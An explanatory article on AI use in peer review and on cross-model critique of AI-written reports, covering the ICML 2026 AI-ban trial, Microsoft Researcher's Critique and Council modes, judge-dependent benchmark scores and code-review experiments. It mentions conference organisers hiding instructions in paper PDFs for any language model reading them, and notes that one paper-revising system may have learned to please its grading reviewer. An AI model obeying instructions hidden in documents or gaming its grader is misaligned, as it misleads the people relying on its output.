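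Selected reviews grew by an average of 21 words and control reviews by 7. Authors also wrote longer replies to selected reviews (855 words) than to control reviews (807 words). Average score changes didn't differ significantly between the groups. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

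In a study by Thakkar and colleagues, two researchers who work on AI compared 100 reviews before and after the reviewers revised them in response to AI feedback. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This is good evidence that following the advice improved a review, but the sample came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the feedback they received. Across all the feedback, an AI model estimated that reviewers adopted only about 18% of the suggestions.

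A more specific review isn't always fairer. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question was clearer but gave the authors more work.

Another reviewer complained that a paper applied its method only to image classification. The AI system suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The researchers had designed the system to sharpen reviewers' existing points, not to add ideas. But the authors received questions written by a language model under a human reviewer's name, and they could not see the system's feedback.

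### A ban on AI at ICML

The ICML 2026 trial tested whether rules about AI change the outcome of peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes the trial's two policies. One banned AI completely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

The organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban from among those whose authors accepted either policy:

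| | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the policies and compared reviews of the same paper from both groups. Average scores differed by only 0.002 points, and reviews were about 5.5% longer where limited use was allowed. In the experiment that randomised papers, reviews were about 7% longer with limited use, and area chairs rated their quality slightly higher. Accounting for length halved that quality advantage, and there was no such advantage in the experiment that randomised reviewers.

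Many reviewers ignored the ban on AI, so comparing the two policies cannot establish that AI use has no effect on scores. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, compared with 91.5% of those allowed limited use. A program that detects AI-written text suggested a much smaller gap. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% of those under the other policy as human-written.

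If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviewers used AI, then:

effect of using AI = effect of the policy / difference in AI use

The trial's margin of error allows for a policy effect of up to about 0.07 points on the average score, in either direction. If AI use differed by 69 percentage points, as the survey found, AI could have moved a user's average score by at most about 0.1 points (0.07 / 0.69). If it differed by 13 percentage points, as the detector found, the limit is about 0.5 points, which is enough to matter for a borderline paper.

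Neither measure of AI use is accurate. Detectors can mistake polished human text for AI writing, and the survey wasn't limited to the randomly assigned reviewers. Award-winning reviewers were overrepresented among its 1,486 respondents, and it excluded people the conference had caught breaking the rules.

In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers who were allowed limited use of AI reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often mentioned their workload or uncertainty about the rules.

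The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs for any language model reading the paper to include two particular phrases in its output, so that they could catch reviewers who broke the ban. This flagged only about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers it had caught. The share of surveyed reviewers who admitted to breaking the ban was far higher than 1.5%, so people who receive a review can't rely on rules or technical traps to find out where its criticism came from.

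Reviewers who pass on AI criticism may still have checked it carefully. Of the reviewers who used AI, 84% said they checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. These are self-reports, so the true figures are probably lower. Even if they are accurate, 17% of these reviewers submitted claims they didn't fully stand behind. One reviewer admitted that AI may have changed their final judgement.

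The recipient of such a review may mistake an AI's objection for an expert's independent judgement when the expert has only skimmed it. An official who gets comments on the bus report could ask the colleague who sent them to show which passage is wrong and explain why it matters. A colleague who has checked the AI's objection can answer as well as if they had thought of it themselves, but one who only pasted it in will probably struggle.

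### Critique and Council in Microsoft's Researcher

Microsoft's Copilot Researcher writes research reports from web pages and a user's work files. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) presents two ways of using models from different companies. In the first, Critique, the work goes as follows:

1. GPT plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft.
2. Claude checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the question, and whether each key claim has a precise citation.
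3. Claude produces an improved report, which goes to the user.

Microsoft says the reviewer strengthens the report without becoming a second author. But when a model rewrites a report based on its own objections, no person chooses which ones to act on. That is risky if most of the objections are as useless as GiveWell found.

The other mode, Council, has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report on the same question. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. If the two reports gave different fuel savings for electric buses, the official would know to check that figure. Critique might give only one of those figures, leaving the official unaware of the disagreement. However, both Council reports can contain the same mistake, which the summary might then present as agreement.

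Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks that the AI search company Perplexity built from its own users' requests. Specialists wrote a rubric for each task, with 39 criteria on average, about half of them on factual accuracy. An AI judge decides whether a report meets each criterion, and harmful or false content can have a negative weight:

score = 100 × total weight of criteria met / total of all positive weights

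Microsoft's Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the *DRACO* paper, which was Perplexity's own. GPT-5.2 graded both and gave Perplexity's system 50.4, so Microsoft's scored about 57.4. This lead is weak evidence that a second model helps, because the two products also differ in how they search, plan and write.

Comparing Researcher with and without Critique is more informative. Critique raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The announcement gives no figure for the overall gain, but if each dimension uses the same 0-to-100 scale as the total, it was probably about 3 points. That would mean more than half of the 7.0-point lead came from something other than the review.

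GPT-5.2 belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the drafts, which raises the possibility of self-preference, although Claude produced the final text. A clearer problem is that the size of a lead depends heavily on the judge. The *DRACO* paper gives these scores from three judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
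| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

The gap between the two Perplexity systems was 3.3 points with Gemini as the judge and 7.1 with GPT-5.2. Microsoft's lead might likewise shrink with a different judge. Only the top four systems kept the same order across judges, although the paper states that the order was stable overall. OpenAI's system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini judged and lost by 9.3 when Claude Sonnet did.

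### Could one model do as well with the same effort?

Critique adds a round of work to the single-model version of Researcher, so some of its gain might come from a second look at the draft, regardless of which model reviews it. A fair test would give the first model the same extra computation to revise its own draft. Microsoft's announcement doesn't include such a test, and the closest tests use computer code and short documents.

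Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 116 programming problems. Each model wrote solutions, and then each reviewed its own and the other's without running the code. The reviewer had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. These are the shares of final programs that passed the tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude |
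|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own work. The difference between the two gains is six problems, which could be due to chance. Claude's reviews also cost more, at $0.44 per problem including the draft, compared with $0.31 for GPT-5.5 reviewing itself.

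Claude did slightly better writing programs from scratch than reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, so the drafts apparently gave it no advantage. Writing from scratch also cost about half as much, at $0.23 per problem. If a critic model is much better than the writer model, it may be simplest to have the critic write the report. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that failed and broke 13 that worked. A system that lets the reviewer rewrite the text, as Critique does, could do similar damage if the reviewer is the weaker model. If the reviewer returned only objections, the original would stay intact until someone had checked them.

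*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews that list faults without rewriting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, a significant improvement.

However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the mixed pair didn't do significantly better. Most of the improvement may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The comparison controlled for the number of reviews but not for the computation used to produce them. It may also have been unfair to Claude, because in one run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the program that counted detections searched for Korean keywords.

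Tutorials are the closest of these pieces to written analysis, and on them every setup with an outside reviewer did better than every setup where Claude reviewed itself. The outside reviewers also made a distinctive kind of mistake, raising false alarms based on their own background knowledge. Song classified 187 of their 1,995 false alarms this way, and 136 of those claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The classification was automatic and unchecked, but a critic model may well call something fictional because it appeared after the model's training. A relay can usually settle this with a quick search.

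Revising a draft may not be the best use of extra computation. A model that criticises and rewrites its answer three times makes seven requests, but it could instead answer the question seven times and return the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that, for the same number of tokens, repeated answering beat two well-known methods of self-criticism. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and majority voting can't be applied to written analyses such as transport reports. Still, the result is a reason to compare any review system with generating more drafts. More drafts may also have worked better than critiques in the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues.

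*AppliedScientist* (2026) had an AI system revise whole research papers over five rounds. The papers improved more when the system received comments from an AI reviewer than when it reused the same general self-review prompt each round. The main weakness is that the same AI reviewer also graded the results, so the system may partly have learned to produce what that reviewer tends to score highly.

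For papers that began as human drafts, a separate AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.50 for the original drafts to 6.15 for each paper's best revision. If scores vary by chance, picking the highest of several will show an improvement even when the paper is no better. The reviewer also never graded the papers that the system revised without comments. The experiment still suggests that specific comments help more than repeatedly asking a model to improve its work, but not that the comments need to come from another company's model.
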